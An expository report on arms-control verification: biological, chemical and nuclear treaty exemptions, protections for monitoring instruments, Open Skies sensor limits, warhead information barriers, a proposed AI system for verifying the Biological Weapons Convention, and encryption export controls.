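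On 25 July 2001, after 23 negotiating sessions, the American ambassador Donald Mahley told the other delegations that the United States would not support the draft protocol "even with changes", according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. He argued that the protocol would do little to deter countries that wanted biological weapons, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The State Department (2001) said the same day that the protocol added "nothing new to our verification capabilities".

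Both arguments against inspections have some force. Vaccine makers and weapon makers use similar equipment, and a weapon maker can clean it with a little notice. Inspectors visiting a biodefence laboratory might also learn which germs its country's vaccines cannot stop. Inspections would be worse than none if they exposed an honest government's weak points and then cleared a dishonest government.

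The visits might still have been useful. A government hiding forbidden work from visitors has to keep false records, coach its staff and move the work away from declared sites, and each of these steps gives a defector or a spy something to report. The Soviet programme had used large institutes whose existence was no secret. Random visits would have made it considerably harder to hide what the institutes were doing, even if they could not have proved it.

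The talks might have failed even without the American rejection, since some states were withholding agreement until others met their demands. After Mahley's speech they had no chance, and Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* describes the immediate breakdown. Brugger's *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* reports that in December the United States proposed ending the negotiating process, and the parties suspended their review conference on its last day.

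Six weeks after Mahley's speech, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed that the United States had been secretly rehearsing the main steps a state or a terrorist might take to build a biological arsenal. The work had started under President Clinton, and its aim was to understand the threat. Officials had built a production plant and a model biological bomb, and planned to make a new strain of anthrax (Brugger, *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*). The plant used equipment that anyone could buy and grew harmless bacteria. The bomb followed a Soviet design, and the new strain would have copied a Russian one that might defeat the American vaccine.

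RFE/RL (2001) reported that the White House acknowledged the programme and called it purely defensive and fully consistent with international agreements. Some officials told journalists that it tested the limits of the BWC.

The bomb was the hardest part to defend. The plant grew nothing that Article I covers, and making a small amount of modified anthrax to test a vaccine is close to standard protective work. But a separate paragraph of Article I bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", with no exemption for protection. The administration could reply that it had no hostile purpose, but the Soviet engineers who drew the design did.

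The United States had itself taken a fairly strict view of this paragraph decades earlier, when Switzerland joined the convention and reserved the right to decide which equipment the ban covered. According to the ICRC, the United States objected that the ban applied to items whose design showed that they could have no use other than the banned one, or which their makers intended to be capable of the banned use. A working copy of a germ bomb seems to fit this description, but an incomplete model may not. If a protective motive made any prototype lawful, every party could build one, and the others would lose the clearest sign that a defensive programme had become offensive.

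Secrecy made the dispute worse. Arms-control specialists complained that the United States had left the projects out of its annual reports, and some suspected that it had rejected the protocol to avoid declaring them. The secrecy had a real justification, since a published study of how to build a cheap germ factory helps people who want one. But if another country had secretly built a germ factory and a bomb and called them defensive, the United States would hardly have believed it. Brugger found that other governments said little in public, even the European ones that had strongly supported the protocol.

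That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before he could be tried. If the FBI was right, the anthrax came from a programme whose purpose really was protective. Article I allows a state to hold an agent if it has a peaceful justification, but that justification does not prevent an employee from misusing the agent.

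### The biological talks in 2026

The parties put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they created a working group to recommend improvements by consensus. The group ended its December 2025 session without a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting*, 2025). The parties' annual meeting that month dealt only with procedure after a dispute in which no other speaker explicitly supported Russia (CBW Events, 2025).

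The talks went better in 2026, and by the end of the August session delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, either formally or in informal consultations, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group is further from success than this figure suggests, because delegates may reopen any agreed passage until they accept the whole report, and the passages still open include some of the oldest disputes. For example, countries that export biological equipment want to keep the right to refuse a sale, while many importers want to restrict that right. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists this dispute among the issues that remain deeply contested.

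The passages on verification are also modest. In August delegates were settling what future discussions of verification might cover, and the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding", as CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reported. Iran and Russia have objected to parts of the draft in recent sessions. Russia wants governments to report on military laboratories that they run abroad. Agreement would therefore lead to more talks about verification before it led to any inspections. (President Trump proposed in 2025 to check compliance with AI instead.)

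The group has scheduled its last session for 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference will consider the result in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to ask whether the work might fit better under another treaty, the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of such weapons.

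### Chemical weapons: one tonne and a declared building

Chemical defence, like biological defence, requires dangerous material because a substitute may behave differently. Engineers therefore test gas masks, detectors and antidotes against real nerve agents. The CWC, which took effect in 1997, permits such work in terms much like the BWC's. Its permitted purposes include those "directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and to protection against chemical weapons", in the text published by India's national authority for the convention, NACWC.

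The negotiators also set quantity limits for the chemicals on Schedule 1, a list of the most dangerous ones, which have few or no civilian uses. It includes sarin, VX and mustard gas. The limits appear in an annex to the treaty, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (the inspectorate, in The Hague) publishes in full in its *Chemical Weapons Convention*. For permitted purposes, no country may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time, or acquire more than one tonne in a year. These limits cover protective work, research, medicine and pharmaceuticals combined.

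The annex also says where a country may make the chemicals:

| Place | Permitted purposes | Yearly production limit | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" | Protective, research, medical, pharmaceutical | Within the national tonne | Declaration and inspection |
| One further facility | Protective | 10 kg | Declaration and inspection |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg each | Declaration and inspection |
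| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g each | None |

The negotiators were strictest about protective work, the purpose most closely connected with armies, although governments find it the easiest to justify. A defence laboratory may not make even one gram of a Schedule 1 chemical for protective purposes unless it is one of the country's two declared sites, whereas a university chemist may make 50 grams for medical research without telling the inspectors.

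The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits the equipment at the single small-scale facility. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the vessels larger than five litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The operators may not set them up for continuous production. Inspectors can check these limits without knowing what the operators intend. The limits also slow a breakout, because a government that decided to cheat would first have to build a bigger plant.

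A government must describe a new small-scale facility to the OPCW at least 180 days before it opens. Each year the government reports what the facility made, used and stored, and what it expects to make the next year. Inspectors then visit to check the records against the stock, and may leave instruments to monitor production.

The CWC's one-tonne ceiling still allows enough nerve agent to kill many people. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed thirteen people on the Tokyo underground with a few litres of impure sarin. But a tonne is too little for the large-scale chemical warfare that the negotiators most wanted to prevent. The parties to the CWC declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in total, including about 40,000 in Russia, so a government that turned its full tonne into weapons would have one forty-thousandth of Russia's old stockpile.

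Saxitoxin, a poison that can build up in shellfish, is on Schedule 1, but laboratories use tiny amounts of it to test seafood. Countries originally had to give 30 days' notice before sending any of it abroad. In 1999 the parties relaxed the rule for medical and diagnostic shipments of up to five milligrams, so that countries need only give notice at the time of the transfer.

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not limit how much purely protective equipment a country can have. Article X preserves every party's right to develop, make, buy, transfer and use means of protection, such as detectors, suits, decontamination equipment and antidotes. Governments report each year on their protective programmes, and the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) has a section on how to do so. Inspectors do not need to know why a country owns a large number of masks, because masks cannot poison anyone.

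Masks can also help an attacker, because troops who use gas must survive it themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile interceptors in 1972 for a similar reason. The negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty accepted the risk, presumably because they were abolishing the weapons altogether. Once a country has given up its chemical weapons, it has no chemical deterrent that a neighbour's masks could weaken.

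Few countries make much use of the exemption. In recent years the OPCW has counted between twenty and thirty declared Schedule 1 facilities, and it carries out around eleven inspections of them in a typical year. There is no public evidence that a government has used such a facility to rebuild an arsenal.

The serious violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention happened outside the declared facilities that inspectors routinely visit. Syria joined the convention in 2013 but concealed part of its programme, and OPCW investigators later attributed several sarin and chlorine attacks to its air force. Britain and its allies blamed Russia for poisoning a former spy in Salisbury in 2018, but Russia denied responsibility. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents from a secret Soviet programme. Routine inspections could not have prevented the attacks in Syria or Salisbury. Any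 party to the convention may demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country, but none is known to have done so.

The Salisbury attack also revealed a gap in Schedule 1. Novichoks were illegal as weapons under the purpose test, but they were not on the schedule. Its one-tonne ceiling and declaration duty cover only the chemicals it lists, so neither applied to them. In 2019 the parties added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical, the first change to the lists since the convention took effect. The OPCW (2020) then explained that the existing rules for declaring Schedule 1 facilities would cover the additions.

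The exemption also complicated the search for a culprit. Russia suggested that the poison might have come from a Western defence laboratory. In May 2018 the Czech president, Miloš Zeman, said that his country had made, tested and destroyed a small amount of a related agent the previous year. Such work can be lawful, and it let Russia point to other governments with some experience of the chemicals, even though that experience was weak evidence against any of them.

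Another exemption in the CWC depends on purpose alone, with no numerical limit, and it has caused more argument. Governments may use toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic related to fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where armed militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than a hundred of the hostages died. The convention did not say whether law enforcement covered chemicals that strong. The parties took nineteen years, until December 2021, to decide that spraying drugs which act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with the exemption, and Russia opposed the decision in the vote. The comparison is imperfect because police work differs from protective research in many ways, but the two exemptions had the same parties and inspectorate.

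### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1950s and 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosives to dig canals, release natural gas and create underground storage. The American programme, Plowshare, carried out 27 tests between 1961 and 1973 and found no commercial use for the technique. The Soviet Union set off more than 120 explosions between 1965 and 1988 and used some of them for industrial purposes, such as putting out fires at gas wells.

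The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) offered countries without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, but not the explosives. Those countries promised not to make or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", whatever the purpose. In return, under Article V, a nuclear-armed state would carry out peaceful explosions for them under international observation, charging as little as possible for the device and nothing for its development. A government might receive patches for its power grid on similar terms, while another party kept the AI model that wrote them. No country without nuclear weapons ever took up the NPT offer, because the economics were poor and few people wanted gas or harbours that the explosions had made radioactive.

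India, which had not joined the NPT, exploded a nuclear device under the desert at Pokhran on 18 May 1974 and called the explosion a peaceful experiment. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied on the condition that India use it only for peaceful purposes. The United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water. Canada had warned India beforehand that it did not regard any nuclear explosion as peaceful. India disagreed, and the 1956 reactor agreement did not define "peaceful". Raja Ramanna, who had directed the project, said in 1997 that the device "was a bomb", and India tested declared weapons the following year.

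The agreement failed because India could interpret "peaceful" to suit itself and Canada had no inspectors at the reactor to prevent the plutonium from leaving. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but India kept the knowledge it had gained. Exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten the conditions on future sales.

In July 1974, less than two months after India's nuclear test at Pokhran, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Either side could have evaded this limit by testing a larger weapon and calling it an excavation. The two countries closed this gap in the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976, which applied the same limit to each peaceful explosion.

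The parties also stopped relying on a declared purpose to distinguish weapons tests from peaceful explosions. They counted any explosion inside a weapons test site as a weapons test and any explosion elsewhere as peaceful, so a seismologist who located a blast would know which treaty covered it. Because they agreed that development tests were not a peaceful application, a government could not develop a new "peaceful" explosive outside the test sites.

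Engineers sometimes needed several explosions at once, for example to dig a long trench. The parties allowed groups with a combined yield of up to 1,500 kilotons, provided that no single charge exceeded 150 kilotons. But from far away, ten explosions within a few seconds can look like one large event, and a foreign seismologist might not notice that one charge was 400 kilotons and the other nine were much smaller. The country carrying out any group explosion above 150 kilotons in total therefore had to admit observers from the other side, who could measure the charges on site.

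This careful drafting prevented evasion of the 150-kiloton limit. It did not stop a government from learning about weapons through explosions below the limit, but this mattered little because both countries could test weapons at those yields anyway. The treaty entered into force only in December 1990, by which time neither country was carrying out peaceful explosions.

A ban on all weapons tests made an exemption harder to justify, because any exempt explosion would give the country conducting it information that others could not lawfully obtain. During the talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, China argued for keeping peaceful explosions, saying that a populous developing country with limited energy and minerals should not give up a promising technology for ever. Other governments replied that a nuclear explosive intended for peaceful use could also serve as a weapon. Special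 designs could reduce the radioactive fallout, but testing them would still teach designers about weapons.

In June 1996, China dropped its demand for an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions in exchange for a promise that the issue could be reconsidered. Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Under Article VIII, a review conference may consider permitting peaceful explosions if a party asks, starting ten years after the treaty enters into force. The conference would have to agree by consensus, and any amendment would have to "preclude any military benefits". Nobody has explained how an amendment could do that, so China gained little beyond a dignified way to drop its demand. The treaty has still not entered into force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China,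 have not done so.

### Why some of the exemptions held

Purpose mattered in all of these agreements, but a purpose test alone did not stop the Soviet germ programme or India's nuclear explosion. The test was still worth including because, without it, the CWC would not yet have covered the chemical used in the Salisbury attack.

Quantity limits suited nerve agents because a small stock cannot cause as much harm as a large one and does not grow by itself. Bacteria multiply, so a gram limit would have restricted them much less. A limit on the size of nuclear explosions does not prevent a country from showing that it can build a bomb. India showed this in 1974 with a device that yielded at most 12 kilotons, far below the 150 kilotons allowed to the superpowers.

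Inspectors could compare declared sites with the records. Under the 1976 treaty, location alone settled the legal question, because an explosion is hard to hide. A nerve-agent laboratory is much easier to hide, as Syria showed, and a list of declared facilities does not help inspectors find undeclared ones.

The chemical exemption's success may also owe less to its drafting than it seems. Most armies had come to see chemical weapons as unreliable and awkward to handle, and a government that does not want an arsenal will respect almost any ceiling. But the United States also saw little military use in biological weapons when President Nixon renounced them in 1969, and the Soviet Union still pursued them. Syria wanted chemical weapons badly enough to conceal them from inspectors. The one-tonne ceiling can fairly be credited only with forcing a government that wanted a chemical arsenal to hide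 it, because the protective exemption did not leave room to build one, whereas Soviet scientists could do much of their biological weapons work in institutes that claimed to be making vaccines.

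## Treaty rules on the inspectors' own instruments

Inspectors depend on cameras, radiation detectors and satellites to check declared sites and search for undeclared ones. A government that is cheating has a reason to interfere with this equipment. An honest government may also dislike it, because an instrument good enough to catch cheating may record secrets unrelated to the treaty. Arms-control agreements have therefore both protected and restricted monitoring tools.

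### Promises not to interfere

The United States and the Soviet Union first protected their monitoring equipment in May 1972. In Article V of the agreement on offensive missiles in *SALT I* (1972) and Article XII of the ABM Treaty, signed the same day, they promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification. Some historians think Moscow accepted spy satellites as legitimate only through these clauses, according to Breaking Defense's *US Missile Warning Sats Fair Game If No New START* (2019).

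Neither agreement defines national technical means. Gleason (2020), writing for the Aerospace Corporation, an American research centre for military space policy, suggests that governments leave the term open to hide their sources and methods and to remain free to use new technologies. A potential cheater may also be more cautious without knowing what the other side can see. The term is broad enough that it would probably cover an AI model that searches satellite images. But the clause would only forbid other parties from jamming or deceiving the model. Exempting it from a cap on training would take a separate provision, like the one the ABM negotiators had to write for large radars.

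The clause protects equipment only if a state uses it to check the treaty in a way consistent with international law, which covers a satellite in orbit but not a spy plane in another country's airspace. The ban on concealment covers only deliberate measures, and under Article V it requires no changes in current construction practices, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

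In later treaties the two governments promised more active help. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, each could ask the other up to six times a year to open the roofs over certain mobile intercontinental missiles and leave the missiles in view of satellites for twelve hours. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never brought into force, had banned encrypting telemetry, the measurements a missile radios back during a test flight, only where this impeded verification, and the two governments argued for years about when it did. The START treaty of 1991 banned nearly all such encryption and required them to exchange recordings of the telemetry.

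These protections last only as long as the treaties that contain them. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Krepon had warned critics who wanted to shelve New START that doing so would weaken the legal protection of monitoring satellites. Aerospace Corporation's *Noninterference with National Technical Means* predicted that the formal prohibitions would lapse with the treaty. Most of the protection has gone, but the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 still protects equipment that monitors nuclear tests.

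Governments still have reasons not to interfere with satellites. Breaking Defense notes that interference with early-warning satellites during a crisis could look like the start of a nuclear attack. Al Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control* proposes a separate treaty against interfering with government and commercial satellites in peacetime. The treaty would protect monitoring even when states cannot agree on any limits to monitor.

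### Cameras with a maximum resolution

The Treaty on Open Skies lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph military activity. President Eisenhower proposed such flights in 1955, but the Soviet Union considered them espionage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020). Soviet negotiators still feared espionage in the 1980s. *Open Skies*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), quotes their objection that an inspector's own plane could carry "appropriate intelligence gear" and examine installations unrelated to the inspection.

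When talks on the Open Skies treaty began in Ottawa in 1990, Western governments wanted twelve types of sensor on the aircraft and Moscow wanted only elementary cameras, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). They eventually agreed on four types, each with a limit on its resolution, the smallest gap at which two neighbouring objects still appear separate. Article IV of the *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) sets these limits, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence and Security Implications of the Treaty on Open Skies* (1993) explains how the negotiators arrived at them.

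| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | Why the negotiators stopped there |
|---|---|---|
| Film cameras | 30 cm | Enough to tell a tank from a truck, too coarse to study the tank's equipment |
| Video cameras | 30 cm | The same standard |
| Infrared scanners, which record heat | 50 cm | NATO wanted 30 cm, but the Soviet Union feared that such detail would help an attacker |
| Imaging radar, which works through cloud | 3 m | The United States did not want to export anything better, and the Soviet Union had first wanted no radar at all |

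Soviet officers knew that American satellites already took sharper pictures than the treaty allows, but they were reluctant to let every other member take equally sharp ones. Western officials worried that detailed photographs might reach terrorists. The East European governments no longer wanted to depend on Moscow for intelligence, so they insisted on access to sensors as good as anyone else's. Because the United States would not sell its best equipment, equal access required a lower limit on image quality for everyone, so the treaty allows only sensors that all members can buy commercially.

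The ceilings also made it easier to share the results. NATO had at first opposed giving its photographs to Warsaw Pact countries, which could study them and learn to hide things better. Once the treaty limited the detail each sensor could record, any government could work out what a flight would reveal without seeing the photographs, so this objection was no longer persuasive. Both countries involved in a flight receive the data, and any other member can buy a copy.

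Inspecting a camera's lens isn't enough to enforce a limit on its resolution, because the camera captures finer detail when the plane flies lower. A camera that can separate objects 30 centimetres apart from a height of 4,000 metres can separate objects about 15 centimetres apart from 2,000 metres. The *Treaty on Open Skies* therefore sets a minimum height for each sensor, and the host may forbid its use if bad weather forces the plane lower. Any member may take part in certifying a new type of aircraft and its sensors. Before a flight, the host can inspect the plane again and demand a demonstration over a test target. The host's monitors then fly with the crew. On the way into and out of the host country, the sensors stay behind covers that can be opened only from outside the plane. The crew may not transmit any of the data during the flight, and afterwards they seal the film in front of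 both sides.

These rules required engineers, who normally try to make sensors sharper, to develop techniques for achieving exactly the permitted resolution in changing weather and flight conditions, according to *When better resolution is not good the treaty on open skies* (1996). The Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency had to develop a dependable radar with a resolution as poor as three metres.

The Senate committee found that the treaty gave the host's monitors no means short of force to stop visitors from leaving with film if the monitors believed a sensor had been misused. The monitors could protest and object to the processing of the film. Checking a camera's exact height and angle during a flight would also be difficult. American officials told the committee that they could guard adequately against illegal sensors, and thought cheating unlikely because Russia would not want to be caught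 violating an agreement meant to build confidence.

The resolution limits became outdated because members could relax them only by consensus. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that commercial satellites came to offer 25-centimetre resolution, sharper than an Open Skies plane could legally take. Even so, some American defence officials objected when Russia replaced film with digital cameras that kept to the 30-centimetre limit. In September 2018 the United States at first refused to certify a new Russian aircraft with such cameras, but signed the certification later that month. Because members certified equipment jointly, any of them could obstruct another's equipment over unrelated grievances.

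The United States left the treaty on 22 November 2020 (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Making a Better Open Skies Treaty*, 2021). Its main complaint was that Russia restricted flights over parts of its territory. Russia then insisted that the remaining members stop sharing data with the United States, and left in December 2021. The ceilings themselves seem to have worked while both countries took part. The United States lost little from them because it had satellites for anything the planes could not see. A country without satellites gained more from the flights but had nothing better to use if the ceiling proved too low.

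### What inspectors may carry, and what they leave behind

The INF Treaty's inspection protocol listed the equipment that inspectors could bring to a missile base: measuring devices, cameras, portable scales, radiation detectors and anything else both sides agreed on. The hosts could examine every item at the border and impound any that could do something unconnected with the inspection. When inspectors wanted a photograph, they asked an escort to take it with a camera that produced two instant prints, one for each side. START had its own list and similar rules.

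Even after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a list of equipment, they disagreed about how to use it. At the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, American inspectors had the right to X-ray missile canisters to check for missiles of a banned type. In March 1990 Soviet officials sent several missiles out without a scan because the two governments were still arguing over how to operate the machine.

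The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has to protect instruments that stay on site after its inspectors leave. Its cameras sit in tamper-evident housings and digitally sign their images so that inspectors can detect a substituted recording. Its seals show whether someone has opened a container, but they do not prevent anyone from opening it.

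These measures cannot protect a camera from a government that no longer wants it. In February 2021 Iran began withholding the recordings from some of the agency's cameras, and in June 2022 it removed 27 of them. Iranian officials also suspected that saboteurs had used the agency's cameras in the June 2021 attack on a centrifuge workshop in Karaj. The agency rejected this and offered Iranian security officials a sample camera to examine before it installed replacements. It had little choice, because a host that cannot look inside an instrument has to take the inspectors' word for what it records.

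### Measuring a warhead without learning its design

The conflict is sharpest when inspectors watch a country dismantle nuclear warheads. They want to know that the objects are real warheads, but detailed radiation measurements would reveal how the warheads work. If the inspectors come from a country without nuclear weapons, showing them the measurements would also break the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

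An information barrier is meant to solve this. According to NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research institute that worked on one, the simplest kind compares detector data with preset criteria and shows "pass" or "fail". For a plutonium warhead, the procedure might run as follows.

1. The host brings a closed container, and the inspectors watch as technicians place radiation detectors beside it.
2. One detector records the energies of the gamma rays. Each isotope of plutonium (a variant of the atom with a particular weight) emits its own set of energies, so the record shows how much plutonium-240 there is for each gram of plutonium-239. Another detector counts neutrons, from which a computer can estimate the total mass.
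3. Electronics inside a shielded box calculate the two values. Nobody sees them.
4. The electronics compare the values with the agreed thresholds. Weapon-grade plutonium contains little plutonium-240, so the first threshold might be a ratio below 0.1. The second might be a mass above two kilograms.
5. A green lamp lights if the object passes both tests, and a red one if it fails either. The device then erases the measurements.

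If the container holds three kilograms of plutonium with a ratio of 0.06, the inspectors see a green lamp and learn neither number. The thresholds have to stay fixed because inspectors who could change the mass threshold and repeat the test could halve the range of possible masses each time. After ten tests, they would know the mass about a thousand times more precisely.

The host worries that the box will leak its measurements, for example through a hidden memory chip, while the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show green whatever it measures. Each side has good reason to distrust a box the other builds alone. The UK government's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* requires both parties to approve any equipment as meeting an agreed specification, unable to acquire sensitive information and able to do only the agreed tasks.

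Inspectors cannot take a box home after use to check that it meets the specification, because it might then contain secrets. One solution is to build several identical copies. Suppose the host supplies ten, and the inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take five of the others home to dismantle. If the host rigged one copy, there would be a one in ten chance that the inspectors used it and a one in two chance that they dismantled it. Rigging more copies would lower the host's chance of cheating undetected, to one in twenty with three rigged copies. This assumes that the inspectors would recognise a rigged copy, so the design has to be simple enough for them to understand completely.

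The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such instruments in the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002, so that the agency could confirm that plutonium from dismantled weapons would not return to weapons. Their engineers developed prototypes that checked the presence, isotopic ratio and mass of plutonium behind an information barrier. The governments then let the project end without placing any material under inspection, although the remaining obstacles were mostly political.

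Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007, partly to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could take part in inspecting the dismantling of them. In role-play inspections, Norway played a nuclear-armed state called Torland and Britain played the non-nuclear Luvania. According to slides published by JAEA (2016), Japan's atomic energy agency, British "inspectors" followed the dismantling of a mock weapon in 2009, and the two countries swapped roles in 2010. Meanwhile, their engineers jointly designed the hardware and software for an information barrier, aiming to let either side authenticate it.

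The UK government (2010) describes the project as a process of building trust despite significant technical and political challenges. The exercises showed that a non-nuclear country could help to design and carry out such an inspection without needing the secrets. But the exercises used stand-ins for the weapon and took place between two friendly NATO allies. A hostile host would have tested the procedures much harder.

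Authentication, the inspectors' checks on the equipment, can cause disagreements even between allies. In an American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011, the team playing the inspectors did not expect to have to justify the checks it wanted to make, and confusion and friction soon followed. The host's suspicion was natural, since a request to open a detector might also be an attempt to learn about the warhead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, which summarises a paper by Los Alamos scientists, concludes that such misunderstandings easily disrupt confidence.

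Even if the instrument works perfectly, its green lamp shows only that a container holds enough weapon-grade plutonium. The host could present a plain lump of the metal and keep the warhead. Inspectors therefore also need to track the object with seals and records from the moment it leaves a missile. This requires them to enter secret buildings, and in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* the host is expected to plan and control their access.

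### An AI system to verify the Biological Weapons Convention

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). He also said that he would meet other leaders about the project (NewsNation, 2025, *Trump announces AI project to enforce bioweapons rules*).

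The proposal was a surprise after more than two decades of American opposition to verifying the convention. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the chemical and biological disarmament blog The Trench, complains that Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject and said little of substance. Fluegel advises the other parties to stop analysing the details and use the political opening. His advice makes sense as diplomacy, but whether anyone can trust the system depends on the details.

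As far as public sources show, by December 2026 the United States had not published a design, demonstrated a prototype or said who would train and certify the model. *The Invisible Inspectors*, an article in the partisan newsletter Malone News, which is sympathetic to the plan, reports that the State Department has described specific applications in Geneva. The article also outlines its own six-part version, which includes searching public DNA databases for signs of engineering, reading scientific papers and patents, and tracking orders for equipment and synthetic DNA. This version is not American policy, but it gives an idea of what such a system might do.

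Such a system would work mostly from outside, like a satellite, using data that its owner could collect without permission. But the Biological Weapons Convention has no clause against interference or concealment like those in the 1972 US-Soviet arms agreements. A government could stop publishing DNA sequences, or publish misleading ones, without violating a rule on verification.

The model's findings would also need checking. Suppose there are 10,000 legitimate laboratories and ten secret weapons projects, and the model detects nine of the ten projects but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the legitimate laboratories. It would then raise 109 alarms, of which 100 would be false. This could still help an inspectorate decide where to go first, but the convention has no inspectorate. If one government ran the model, that government would choose which alarms to publicise. Malone News tests its scheme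 on the origins of Covid-19, focusing on a laboratory in Wuhan and its American partners. China would be unlikely to accept a finding against that laboratory from a model trained in the United States.

An AI system could instead work inside laboratories, reading their records and reporting only whether it had found a problem. This would resemble an information barrier, and might reassure companies with trade secrets and governments that do not want to reveal gaps in their vaccines. But an information barrier compares a measurement with an agreed number, whereas the convention's only test is whether the work has a peaceful justification. A model that applied this test would be making a legal judgement, and an accused government would want to know the reasons, which might well be the secrets the barrier was meant to protect.

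Joint certification would also be harder for an AI model than for a warhead detector. Engineers can take a simple detector apart and understand every component, but nobody can yet predict confidently from a large AI model's weights what it will do in all circumstances. The parties could still agree on the training data, train the model together and test it on invented cases. Choosing copies at random would not help, because the copies are identical and would all share any hidden flaw.

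The East European demand for equal sensors would probably come up again, since few governments would accept judgements from a system that only their rivals could run. Sharing a camera with 30-centimetre resolution was fairly safe, but a model that can recognise a weapons project from scattered clues may contain enough knowledge to help somebody run one. Giving the weights to 189 parties would spread that knowledge. Following the Open Skies approach would mean making the model weak enough to share, but it might then miss the most sophisticated programmes, which matter most.

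The coverage would also have to be broad. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that measures to strengthen the convention must cover threats to agriculture and materiel, and threats that AI makes possible. A model that learned mainly to recognise work on human diseases could miss a programme aimed at wheat.

A much smaller tool would avoid most of these problems. Few officials read the annual reports that governments already exchange under the convention. A model could translate them, compare each with the previous year's, and flag a laboratory that had disappeared from the list or a figure that did not add up. It would need only the information governments had already chosen to share, and any party could check what it flagged by reading the passage. It would not find a programme that a government had left out of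 its reports from the beginning.

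## Export controls on security software, from encryption to frontier models

While negotiating limits on encrypted missile telemetry with Moscow, the US government was also restricting encryption in commercial software, for a related reason. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign traffic, and software that hides a bank transfer from thieves can also hide a spy's messages.

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad. They restrict who may have a technology, however powerful it is, so a government that wants to avoid restricting defenders has to decide which recipients or activities it trusts. Governments have faced that decision over hacking tools and, in June 2026, over two frontier AI models.

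### Encryption as a munition

Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled encryption through the US Munitions List, which also covered tanks and missiles. The list included cryptographic software with "the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality", whatever its purpose. A few products were exempt, including cash machines and software that only checks whether someone has altered a message.

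A programmer could turn an exempt function into a controlled one with little effort. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote a short program, Snuffle, that turned a hash function, an exempt tool for detecting alterations, into a cipher. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export it, and he sued.

Companies could get quick approval to export software with short keys, typically 40 bits long, so Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys and foreigners one with 40-bit keys. An attacker can break a cipher by trying every key, and each extra bit doubles the work. At a billion keys per second, trying them all takes about 18 minutes for 40-bit keys, 2.3 years for 56-bit keys, and about $10^{22}$ years for 128-bit keys. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message from Netscape's 40-bit version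 in eight days, mostly on office workstations.

Export controls left foreign customers less protected against criminals as well as American spies, and American companies risked losing those customers to foreign suppliers, who already sold several hundred encryption products. Many Americans also used the weak browser because it was easier to obtain. Phil Zimmermann, who had written the email encryption program PGP, spent three years under criminal investigation after copies spread abroad. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996.

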